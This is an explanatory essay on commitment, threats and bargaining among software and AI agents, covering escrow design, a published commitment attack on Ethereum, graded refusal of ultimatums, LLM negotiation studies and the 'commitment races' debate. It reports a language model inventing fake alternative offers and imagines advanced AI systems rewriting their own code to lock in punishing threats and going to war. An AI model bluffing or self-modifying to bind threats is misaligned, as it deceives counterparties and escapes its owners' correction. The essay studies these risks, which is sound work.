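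Someone still has to act as arbiter. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) proposes a service on the Solana blockchain that any program there can call. A randomly selected jury looks at encrypted evidence and votes in secret. Jurors who vote with the final ruling earn money, and those who vote against it lose some of their own. Appeals enlarge the jury in steps from 3 to 31. If each juror is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 3 is right about 78% of the time and a majority of 31 about 99%. If jurors are usually wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong ruling. Because jurors are paid to agree with the majority, anyone who can sway most of them also has a way to sway the rest.

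### Testing a market before agents use it

The hash-based escrow fails the test of Stackelberg resilience, and the escrow with an arbiter passes. In the full definition, a game is *k*-resilient if it passes no matter which *k* of its players can commit, and fully resilient if it passes when all of them can.

Both escrows are 1-resilient, meaning they withstand commitments by any one party. If only the seller can commit, for instance, its commitment changes nothing, because the buyer makes no decision between the commitment and the delivery. The hash-based escrow fails only when both sides can commit, so testing it against one committing agent at a time would not reveal the problem.

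Landis and Schwartzbach prove that resilience has "downward closure", meaning that a *k*-resilient game is also resilient when fewer than *k* players can commit. This follows because an agent that commits last can't undo an attack by those before it. A designer therefore doesn't need to know which agents will be able to commit, and can test only the case where all of them can. In a market with four parties, this cuts the number of commitment orders to test from 64 to 24. For two parties with visible moves, the designer can run the earlier algorithm twice, once with each party as the leader. Auctions are harder to test because they usually involve more than two parties and hidden bids.

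A market can fail the test without being dangerous. The prisoner's dilemma also fails it, because conditional commitments raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. A designer has to check who gains and who loses when the outcome changes.

Passing the test isn't a guarantee either, since it covers only the moves in the model. Suppose that, in the escrow with an arbiter, the buyer has paid in its $60 and the seller binds itself not to deliver unless the buyer sends another $35 directly. If the buyer refuses, it disputes and gets its $60 back, for a net gain of $0. If it pays, it still gains $5, so it pays, and the seller has raised the price from $60 to $95. Neither escrow model includes direct payments, so the test would not find this attack in either. Agents that trade will usually be able to send money outside the escrow, and a designer should include such payments in the model.

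### Threats over the order of transactions

In a sandwich attack, a blockchain operator trades just before and just after someone else. On a decentralised exchange, where traders state the worst price they will accept, the attack pushes the price to that limit. But it takes up block space and incurs fees, and some of the profit goes to others. Landis and Schwartzbach designed the attack in their popsicle example to avoid this waste by having the user pay the operator directly. In their model, users never make such payments when nobody can commit.

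*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to threaten the people who secure the Ethereum blockchain. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one participant to propose a block of transactions and a committee to vote on which block is the latest. A committee member earns a reward for its vote only if the next proposer includes that vote in its block.

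The next proposer can abuse this power. Before the vote, it tells the committee to ignore the new block and vote for the one before it, and commits to including only votes that comply. If fewer than 40% of the committee vote for the new block, the proposer can replace it and take the profits from its transactions. Only members who complied then get their usual reward. If the attack fails, nobody on the committee gets the reward, so a member never loses by complying.

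The attack can still fail, though, if enough members expect each other to refuse. An attacker that will also propose a later block can prevent this by threatening to leave out the votes of anyone who refuses now and happens to vote just before that block. Each member has a 1 in 32 chance of voting then, so complying is strictly better whatever the others do.

The threat needs a real commitment because proposers earn money for each correct vote they include. Sarenche and colleagues suggest a deposit that a contract destroys if the proposer breaks its word, for which the proposer could reuse money it has already staked on Ethereum. They estimate that a successful attack would earn about €170, or 56% more than a normal block. At October 2024 prices, the largest group of validators could make almost €234,000 a day. The committee members lose nothing by giving in. The proposer whose block disappears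 bears the losses, along with anyone who relied on a transaction in it.

Their proposed fix takes the decision away from the next proposer by also counting a vote as on time if more than half of the next committee has signed it. They prove that, under some assumptions, this gives an equilibrium in which the attack fails, and estimate that a practical version would make blocks about 14% larger. Two of the researchers work at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum, and the team reported the problem to the foundation when they found it.

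Commitments can also restrain whoever runs a market. Hajjar (2024), in *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, considers an exchange funded by many small investors. The exchange's managers want to take part of the investors' fee income as a charge. The investors could move to a copy of the exchange that has no such charge. But traders prefer the larger market, so in the model an exchange that already has all the trade can introduce a small charge without losing anyone. A contract that moves the investors' funds to the copy and locks them there if the charge exceeds a set limit would give the managers a reason to stay below that limit.

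All these results come from mathematical models, and none of the papers reports such an attack on a live market. The attack on Ethereum looks the closest to practical. It takes only one validator with the minimum stake, and more than 90% of validators already run add-on software that, with some changes, could carry the attacker's instructions. Landis and Schwartzbach's nearest real example is ransomware.

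## Take-it-or-leave-it offers and how to answer them

Suppose two agents can share 100 points if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. One of them, the proposer, commits to demanding 90, and the other, the responder, can verify that the demand is final. A responder that cares only about its own points accepts, because 10 is better than nothing.

The responder does much better if it commits first. If the proposer knows that the responder has already committed to refusing anything below 50, it offers 50, because demanding 90 would get it nothing. The responder could even commit to refusing anything below 90, since a self-interested proposer would rather have 10 than nothing.

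A demand for 90 is harsh, but it isn't a threat, because refusing it only means there is no deal. The post *ultimatum game* describes a car buyer who seems credibly stubborn about paying no more than $5,300, which would leave the seller with 10% of the gains from the sale. A seller who refuses still has the car. By contrast, when A threatened to buy up the part that B's company needed, B would have lost $20,000 by refusing. Someone making an ultimatum can therefore take at most the whole gain from a deal, while someone making a threat can also take what the target already had.

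### Open and sealed demands

Now suppose that each agent has to bind itself to a demand of either 40 or 60. If both demand 60, there is no deal. If both demand 40, the remaining 20 points go to nobody. (The numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any published model.)

| | Agent 2 demands 40 | Agent 2 demands 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| Agent 1 demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

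If demands are open and agent 1 goes first, it demands 60. Agent 2 sees this and demands 40, because demanding 60 would leave it with nothing. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself first.

If demands are sealed, each agent chooses without seeing the other's. One agent demanding 60 and the other 40 is still an equilibrium, but if the agents are in identical positions, they have no way to tell which of them should demand 60. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each demands 60 with the same probability *p*. An agent that demands 40 always gets 40, while one that demands 60 gets 60(1 − *p*) on average. These are equal when *p* is one third. Each agent then gets 40 on average, and one time in nine both demand 60 and get nothing.

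Sealing removes the first mover's advantage but adds a risk of no deal. In this example, it lowers agent 1's average from 60 to 40 without helping agent 2, which averages 40 either way. Of the 20 points lost, about 11 are lost when the agents' demands are incompatible, and about 9 go unclaimed when both demand 40.

Sealed demands work better if the agents can share what they leave unclaimed. Each then gets 50 points when both demand 40, so demanding 60 is less tempting. In equilibrium, each agent demands 60 one time in five, both demand 60 one time in 25, and each averages 48 points. With this sharing rule, Agent 2 does better with sealed demands than with open ones.

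If agents can demand any amount from 0 to 100, any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium. Both agents demanding 100 is also an equilibrium, because neither could get anything by asking for less.

### Why both sides may demand too much

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford gave the first formal model of how attempts at commitment can prevent a deal. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reconstructs the argument with a slightly simpler model. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each privately learns what it would cost to back down. With probability *q* the cost is more than the whole amount being divided, so the bargainer is stuck with its demand. Otherwise backing down is free. A high demand is tempting because a bargainer may be bound while the other is free to give in.

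For every *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the bargainers fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is less than one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of no deal, so weak commitment devices can cause conflict too.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, any attempt to commit to a demand succeeds with a fixed probability, however large the demand, and each side ends up demanding the full amount.

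Suppose each attempt to claim all 100 points succeeds 80% of the time, and the agents split the points evenly if neither succeeds. If agent 2 tries and agent 1 waits, agent 1 gets 50 points when agent 2 fails, or 10 on average. If agent 1 also tries, it gets 100 when only its own attempt succeeds (16% of the time) and 50 when both fail (4%), or 18 on average. Agent 1 therefore tries unless trying carries a penalty of more than 8 points. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, and when both try, 64% of the time both succeed and neither gets anything.

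If attempts to commit never fail, an agent gains nothing by claiming everything when the other is sure to do the same. If committing also lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, waiting is the better reply, so there are equilibria in which one agent takes everything and the other waits. But there is also an equilibrium with a high probability of conflict, because nothing determines which agent should wait. Making commitments more reliable therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the agents also know who goes first.

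These results change if a larger demand makes it harder for the other side to give in. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) studies a model in which bargainers who back down take a penalty that grows with the size of their concession. Suppose the penalty is one point for each point conceded, and there is only one round of bargaining. Agent 1 demands 90 and agent 2 demands 50, so their demands exceed the 100 points available by 40. If agent 2 gives in, it gets 10 points and loses 40 to the penalty, which is worse than no deal. If agent 1 gives in, it gets 50 and loses 40, which leaves it with 10. So agent 2 holds firm and agent 1 backs down, because agent 1's large demand has made agent 2's commitment credible.

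In the full model, bargaining can go on for many rounds. Dutta shows that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. (In the model, this means they never stick to a plan when another available plan would be better for both.)

Software agents can make both kinds of commitment. A spending limit is like the commitments in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, because it holds or fails regardless of how unreasonable the demand is. A deposit that an agent loses bit by bit as it concedes is closer to those in Dutta's. The deposit looks safer where agents are likely to make incompatible demands.

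With more than two bargainers, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies players who can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some amount, where each declaration binds only with some probability. If everyone has to agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough players and declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave a stubborn player out of the deal.

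### How small costs can favour the responder

The agent that makes the offer may gain nothing from being able to commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two sides that commit, at the same time, to the smallest share they will accept. They see each other's commitments, and then one of them proposes a split. Committing has a small cost, which rises with the share claimed.

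Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 100 points, and that without a deal the proposer gets 10 and the responder gets nothing. If neither can commit, the proposer keeps all 100, because the responder has no reason to refuse. If both can commit, the proposer will see the responder's minimum before making an offer and can match it. The proposer doesn't commit, because that would only reduce its payoff. The responder expects this and commits to accepting no less than 90, which leaves the proposer with the same 10 it would get without a deal.

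When bargaining can continue for many rounds, the responder still has an advantage, but a smaller one. If a point in the next round is worth 90% of a point now, and committing barely reduces a player's payoff, the first proposer gets about 47 points and the responder about 53. Without commitments, those shares would be reversed. Miettinen and Perea stress that this result depends on commitments expiring after each round. If they carried over to later rounds, the players would waste some of the points.

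In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested the one-round version on 288 students in Germany. Pairs divided €12, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer couldn't see the smallest offer the responder would accept. In a second version, the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In a third, both sides could commit.

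A responder who cared only about money would have committed to €10 whenever possible. Responders committed to about €6.40 on average, and none committed to €10. When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, usually to an equal split, although the theory predicts that they gain nothing by it. The students played 16 rounds, each with a new partner. In the late rounds, almost no money was wasted in the versions with commitment, while refusals in the ordinary game still wasted a significant amount.

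Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this restraint. An AI agent that only maximises its owner's payoff would have neither motive.

### Refusing some of the time

A responder that can't bind itself first may still be able to discourage harsh demands. Refusing every offer below 50 would discourage them, but both sides get nothing whenever someone makes such a demand anyway. People are usually less strict. According to *ultimatum game*, they almost always accept $5 out of $10, and the further an offer falls below that, the more often they refuse it.

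The post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends a precise version of this, taken from a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the responder thinks 50 is fair and the proposer demands 80, the responder accepts with a probability just below 62.5%. The proposer then averages just under 50, because 62.5% of 80 is 50, and it would have done better to ask for 50. The same calculation works for other demands:

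| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Responder averages about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 83.3% | 33 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 5.6 |

The responder should reduce its chance of accepting a little further as demands grow, so that the proposer does worse the more it asks for. A commenter on the post suggested the simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. That also makes 50 the best demand, but the responder then refuses even equal splits half the time.

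If the proposer gets something without a deal, refusal hurts it less, and the responder has to refuse more often. Let *D* be the demand, *F* the share that the responder considers fair for the proposer, and *N* what the proposer gets without a deal. The probability of acceptance *p* must satisfy

$$p < \frac{F - N}{D - N}.$$

This policy has a credibility problem of its own. Once the proposer has demanded 80, the responder gets 20 by accepting and only 12.5 on average by following the policy, so a responder that plays only once would rather accept. For the policy to be credible, the responder has to bind itself to it or have a reputation to protect, and the proposer has to know this before making its demand. As with any random commitment, the proposer also needs a way to check that the responder will use the stated odds.

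Refusal must also end the negotiation. If the responder will consider a second offer, but only a fair one, the proposer can demand 90, which the responder accepts just under 55.6% of the time, and ask for 50 if that fails. The proposer then gets about 72 on average. The responder could refuse to deal after any unfair first offer, but then the agents would miss a deal when the proposer returned with a better offer for an honest reason, such as learning that the goods were worth more. With a verified ultimatum, the responder knows that no second offer is coming.

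### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Reasonable agents can disagree about what split is fair. In the €12 experiment, the proposer gets €2 without a deal. Splitting the money equally gives each side €6, but splitting the gain from agreeing equally gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. If the proposer asks for €7 and the responder thinks €6 is fair, a responder following the formula accepts just under 80% of the time. About one deal in five then fails, but all of them would fail if the responder insisted on €6.

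In the post *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the responder refuses unfair offers just often enough that the proposer can't expect to gain by making one. The post stresses that the aim is not to retaliate, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

The policy wastes more when the two agents disagree more about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks it deserves 80 out of 100 and the responder thinks 50 is fair, they fail to agree more than 37.5% of the time. Applying the policy separately to each clause of a contract also makes failure more likely. With ten disputed clauses and a five in six chance of accepting each, the chance of accepting the whole contract is only 16%. An agent should therefore judge a contract as a whole, although that requires it to put a value on every clause.

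If a responder moves its idea of fairness toward the proposer's after every refusal, the proposer can gain by pretending to hold a standard of fairness that favors itself. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests that an agent facing a very different kind of mind should probably not adjust at all. This protects the agent from manipulation, but two agents that both follow the advice will keep losing deals for as long as they disagree.

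### A proposer that is already bound

Suppose the proposer bound itself to demand 80 before it learned of the responder's policy. Refusing can't change this demand, so the responder loses 7.5 points on average by following its policy.

The same post argues that the responder should follow the policy even if the proposer can't react to anything, like a stone with "Threat" written on it. If the responder makes an exception for proposers that can't back down, proposers will make sure they can't, for instance by sending an agent with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff.

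This reasoning depends on future proposers learning about the policy. Suppose 90% of responders accept any offer, 10% use graded refusal, and a proposer can't tell them apart. If it demands 80 from everyone, it averages about 77. Graded refusal keeps the proposer's average payoff from those responders only just below 50, so a few responders that always accept are enough to make harsh demands profitable. If that 10% refused outright instead, the proposer would still average 72, and demanding 80 would be a bad choice only if more than 37.5% of responders refused outright. Graded refusal therefore protects an agent best when proposers can verify the agent's policy before they bind themselves.

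Even then, a proposer can adopt an equally rigid policy of demanding 80 whatever the responder's policy is. If neither side gives way, more than a third of their deals fail. One commenter on the post objects that both sides face the same problem, since each wants to be the one whose policy doesn't depend on the other's. Targets of threats might have an advantage if they can cooperate with one another, but the commenter notes that other factors could favour the threateners.

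Another commenter points out that you would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward your car, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. The author replies that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody sent to influence it. This distinction is sensible, but an agent can apply it only if it can tell which kind it is facing.

### Using the same policy against threats

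The author of the post also applies graded refusal to threats. Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and *c* what it loses by carrying out the threat, both compared with making no threat. The threat doesn't pay if the target refuses with a probability *r* such that

$$r > \frac{g}{g + c}.$$

The post's example is a game of chicken in which a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash leaves that driver with −100. Compared with the fair outcome, going straight gains 3 if the other driver swerves and loses 102 in a crash, so the other driver only has to refuse to swerve about 3% of the time to make going straight unprofitable. That is far better than never swerving, which would cause a crash every time the opponent was committed to going straight.

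The policy works much less well against a threat that is cheap to carry out. When A threatens to buy up the part that B needs, A gains $5,000 if B gives in and loses only $2,000 if it has to make the purchase. B would have to refuse more than 71% of the time to make the threat unprofitable on average. The policy might still be worthwhile if A knows about it in time, but if A mistakenly made the threat anyway, B would lose almost $16,000 on average, compared with $5,000 if it gave in.

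An ultimatum is safer to refuse than a threat, because the responder loses only what the proposer offered. This difference is especially important when the target doesn't know how much the other side stands to gain or lose. In that case, the post advises not giving in, which is reasonable for an agent offered 10 points out of 100 but dangerous for one facing a $20,000 loss.

Refusing does nothing to discourage a mere warning. As another commenter notes, someone who ignores "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" will lose the house.

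### How language models answer ultimatums

An agent can follow any of these policies only if it can compare an offer with what it would get by refusing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. When the models divided 100 points in an ultimatum game, their average offers ranged from 20 to 60. Only one model's average matched the human average of 40.

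The study then gave each model a fixed set of offers, from 10 to 50 points, under two sets of rules. A model that refused an offer got nothing under the usual rules and 40 points under the other rules, so under those it should have rejected anything below 40. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers of 37 or less in over 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

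The other models made various mistakes. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even taking 10 points when refusing paid 40. Qwen3-32B began rejecting low offers when refusing paid 40, but it still accepted offers of 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf suggests it was reproducing a threshold from human experiments, in which people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Two other models refused nearly every offer, even when refusing paid nothing.

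These are small models, and today's best ones would probably do better. But anyone can download an open-weight model and try a range of offers on it, so before committing to a demand, a proposer could find out how little the model will accept.

### How firmly language models bargain

Larger models have done better at avoiding bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

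The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about how much value is lost by waiting, this delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

How the agents divided the gains depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But the most important factor was how patient the agents were told to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain.

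A company can therefore instruct its agent to act more patient than the company is, much as a buyer can send a representative who has no authority to pay above a set price. Both agents in the experiment knew each other's patience settings, but in other negotiations any agent could claim to be patient, so the other side would need a way to check that agent's instructions.

A high rate of agreement can also hide weak bargaining, since an agent that accepts every ultimatum will always reach a deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 price negotiations each against simulated opponents, some of which bargained aggressively. The leading models almost always made a deal when one was possible, but they differed in the share of the gain they won.

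Some weaker models quickly reveal how little they would accept. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two values. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. Three of the models, when selling, often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to.

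In another part of the study, Shah and colleagues varied how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were. The models mostly ignored these changes. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and some models conceded more when they were in a strong position. One model also invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. The other side could have caught these bluffs if it had been able to check them.

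None of these haggling experiments gave agents a way to prove that an offer was final. In the contract experiment described earlier, the stronger player did better when it called an offer final, even though it could still have improved the offer. A verifiable ultimatum would presumably have more effect than a bluff on models that already give in to bluffs.

People may be less willing than these models to accept an AI agent's ultimatum. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) surveyed 2,658 people in the UK and the US about how to behave in games where language models act for someone else. Respondents considered it more appropriate for a person to refuse an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. This fits earlier experiments the study cites, in which people demanded more when a language model made the offer. But respondents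 found it no less appropriate for a machine to refuse an offer than for a human to refuse one. An owner who lets an AI agent refuse offers might therefore meet little objection.

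## The race to commit first

In most of the games above, the agent that commits first gets the better deal, such as the coin or 60 of the 100 points. The rules of those games fix who goes first, but outside a model, agents may have to compete to do so. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this competition could push agents to commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results.

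The argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is the better option, even if the threatener arranged things that way on purpose. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents like this yield to commitments they learn about.
2. Each agent therefore gains by binding itself before the other does. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.
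3. Agents therefore bind themselves before they have learned and thought enough.
4. Some of them do so without knowing about each other and lock in demands that can't both be met, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels.

An agent also has good reasons to wait, since a hasty commitment can hurt it. Kokotajlo claims that the race shifts the balance towards haste. The agents would all do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest.

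A reputation for refusing can slow the race, but Kokotajlo thinks it counts for less when a single encounter matters enough. He is tentative about all this and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

### Two ideas of bullying

Agents can end up in such a conflict even if they only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each think about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They go to war when they meet years later.

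Both are standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For example (this one is not from the post), suppose two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and agent 1 can use at most 50 hours while agent 2 can use all 100. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives agent 1 about 33 hours and agent 2 about 67, two thirds of what each could use.

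If agent 1 follows the Nash solution and agent 2 follows the other solution, their demands total 117 hours. Each asks only for what it considers fair and sees the other as a bully. If they had discussed what they considered fair before committing, they could have agreed on almost any division between the two solutions.

### What "first" means

The advantage in this race depends on what each agent knows about the other when it decides, not on which one commits earlier by the clock. If agent 1 binds itself on Monday and agent 2 binds itself on Wednesday without hearing of agent 1's commitment, agent 1 has no advantage and their demands may clash.

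An agent can in effect move first before it has committed to anything, if the other agent can predict its choice, as in the simulation games above. For example, if agent 2 works out on Monday that agent 1 will demand 60 points on Friday whatever happens, agent 2 may settle for 40 on Tuesday.

Thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because working out what the opponent will demand has the same effect as reading its commitment. The race therefore cuts into thinking time in particular, since an agent that wants to avoid being influenced has to commit before it studies the other side, when it knows least about which commitments are safe.

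Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first would be especially strong in "acausal" bargaining, where agents never communicate and each acts on its own reasoning about what the other would do. It is unclear whether such bargaining will ever matter, but two purchasing agents that can read each other's programs face a milder version of the same problem.

### Would capable agents yield?

Kokotajlo gives three reasons why AI systems might not avoid carrying out brutal threats and fighting ruinous battles as well as people do today. An AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code, which people can't do. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and have less reason to care about its reputation. The post mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and was lucky that she couldn't commit to it.

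Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the first step of the argument. He thinks a race happens only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. An agent gains nothing by making an unfair demand of an opponent that uses graded refusal, however early it makes the demand, so it has no reason to race.

An agent like this falls outside Kokotajlo's argument because it sometimes turns down an offer it would gain by accepting. So the disagreement is about how common such agents will be. Developers may build agents that pick the best response to whatever they face, since that works well in most tasks and is the standard textbook recommendation.

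*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), a post by Anthony DiGiovanni, also objects that a policy of demanding a fair share and refusing unfair ones solves the whole problem only if nearly every agent adopts it or the other side chooses its demand in response to the policy.

The other side may not respond to the policy at all. Like the rigid proposers described above, it may refuse to adjust because it fears exploitation, just as the fair agent does.

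DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all come to reason alike about bargaining, which might lead nearly all of them to adopt the policy. Agents may have to make important bargains long before they are capable enough to converge. How well a bargaining method works also depends on whom an agent bargains with. An agent that has mostly dealt with pushovers learns to ask for more than an agent that has mostly dealt with stubborn opponents, and both may be right about the opponents they have met.

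DiGiovanni still doesn't expect harsh demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but thinks people are too sure of this.

### Do agents have to hurry?

The third step is that agents bind themselves before they have thought enough. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent agent wouldn't need to, because it can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look at the other side's commitment until it has made its own. An opponent gains nothing by committing early against an agent that isn't looking.

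An agent can predict a very simple opponent, like the stone with a threat written on it, even without examining it. The post replies that real stones have no power, and that any powerful agent has a complicated history that others can easily avoid simulating.

The post's author at first gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately. Within days the author became less sure, having found what may be a fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses to yield except to opponents that made themselves rigid before they could know about this exception. The exception saves the agent from pointless fights and, by its own terms, doesn't encourage anyone to become rigid. But if many agents reason this way, those that became rigid early, without knowing why it would help them, do best after all, and the race could start again.

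DiGiovanni argues that a system's skill at other tasks, even if great enough to make it dangerous, is weak evidence that it would find a better answer than racing to commit first. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents want to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and better tools help them do it. In a dispute over how to divide something, they want different outcomes, and better tools also help each of them hold out for more. Similarly, a chess program that improves will beat more opponents, but it won't get any better at beating a copy of itself.

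Another objection is that an agent fooled by "commit now, before the others do" would also be fooled by many other bad arguments for acting hastily, and so would never become capable enough to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

### Does updatelessness help?

Some researchers think agents could avoid the race by being "updateless". An updateless agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet learned anything about its situation, and then sticks to it. In the coin game, an ordinary agent that learns of the threat hands over the coin. If threateners can predict an updateless agent's policy, the best policy for it to choose may be never to hand over the coin. It then keeps the coin without binding itself in advance.

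Defenders of updatelessness add that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn all about its opponent and still act as it would have wanted to before it learned anything. It could also ask what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen, which would rule out commitments made only through carelessness. DiGiovanni accepts this last point, on the large assumption that an agent can act this way and prove to others that it does. If agents 1 and 2 came into conflict over computing time only because neither had thought of the other's idea of fairness, updatelessness could prevent the conflict.

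Both agents can still end up with nothing if each deliberately ignores what the other demands. In the earlier game, each agent demands 40 or 60 points, and both get nothing if both demand 60. An agent that ignores the other's actual demand has to rely on its prior beliefs, and it expects to do better by demanding 60 whenever it thinks the chance that the other also demands 60 is below one third. If agent 1 puts that chance at 20% and agent 2 puts it at 30%, both demand 60 and get nothing, even though each followed the best policy given its initial beliefs.

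An agent can let some information about its opponent affect its choices and ignore the rest, but it needs a way to decide what to ignore. Giving in to a demand avoids a fight but rewards the opponent for making it, while ignoring the demand removes that reward but risks a fight. The better choice depends on what kind of opponents the agent expects, so two agents with different expectations can choose to ignore different information.

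Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments all at once. He recalls once resolving to be updateless from then on, and later being glad that the resolution couldn't bind him.

### When demands overlap

Demands often clash even when nobody can commit. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 bargaining trials between language-model driving agents ended without agreement. In trials that ended in agreement, an agent tended to lower its bid after the other pushed, which an agent that has locked in its demand can't do. In trials that broke down, the agent tended to raise its bid instead.

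The damage depends on what happens when demands are incompatible. The post that calls races a technical problem suggests ensuring that demands that overlap slightly cause only a small loss. Suppose two agents each commit to take 51% of a pie without seeing the other's commitment. Each also commits to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment leads to a slightly larger one, but the process settles at 47% for each agent, so they lose 6% of the pie rather than all of it.

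Under this rule, each point of overlap between equal demands destroys three points of the pie. Two agents that demand 55% each end up with 35%, and two that demand 60% each end up with 20%. Destroying more than the overlap is meant to discourage greed. If only the overlap were destroyed, an agent facing a 51% demand would get 49% whether it asked for 49% or 70%, so it might as well ask for 70% in case the other agent demanded less. Under this rule, asking for 70% leaves it with 28%.

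Yudkowsky has proposed a gentler procedure, in which each agent starts from the deal it considers fair and then makes repeated concessions. If the fair deal is worth 100 to each side, an agent might next offer one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then one worth 96 and 98. The two agents should reach a deal somewhere between their starting points, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

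Both sides have to agree to such a procedure, though, and DiGiovanni explains why one might refuse. Suppose agent 1 is confident that agent 2 will back down if a clash would be very harmful. If agent 1 joined the procedure, clashes would do less harm and agent 2 might demand more, so agent 1 stays out. Agent 2 could promise not to raise its demand if agent 1 joins, but for the promise to be credible, it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise. Researchers studying safe Pareto improvements look for changes that would leave both sides better off despite such problems.

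### Committing to part of a plan

The argument so far treats a commitment as a single, final demand. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents can bind themselves in stages. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want to divide something, such as computing power or influence over the goals of an AI system they will train together. Each eventually commits to a bargaining program, which uses information about the other's program to choose what to demand and what to do if there is no deal. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

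Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. Until then, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- **Commit to a constraint on its program.** Alice might rule out ever accepting less than 40%, or hand the negotiation to a successor that she has trained to reason in a particular way. Bob may learn of this only after a delay.
- **Open or close an information channel**, such as a server that both agents trust to report commitments.
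- **Prepare**, by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

Partial commitments relieve some of the pressure to commit first. If Alice and Bob each rule out accepting less than 40%, both are protected and can take their time over the remaining 20%. Partial commitments can still clash, for instance if each rules out accepting less than 55%. An early commitment can also constrain how an agent bargains. For example, a developer could publish a document that requires its agents to bargain impartially, and let others audit it.

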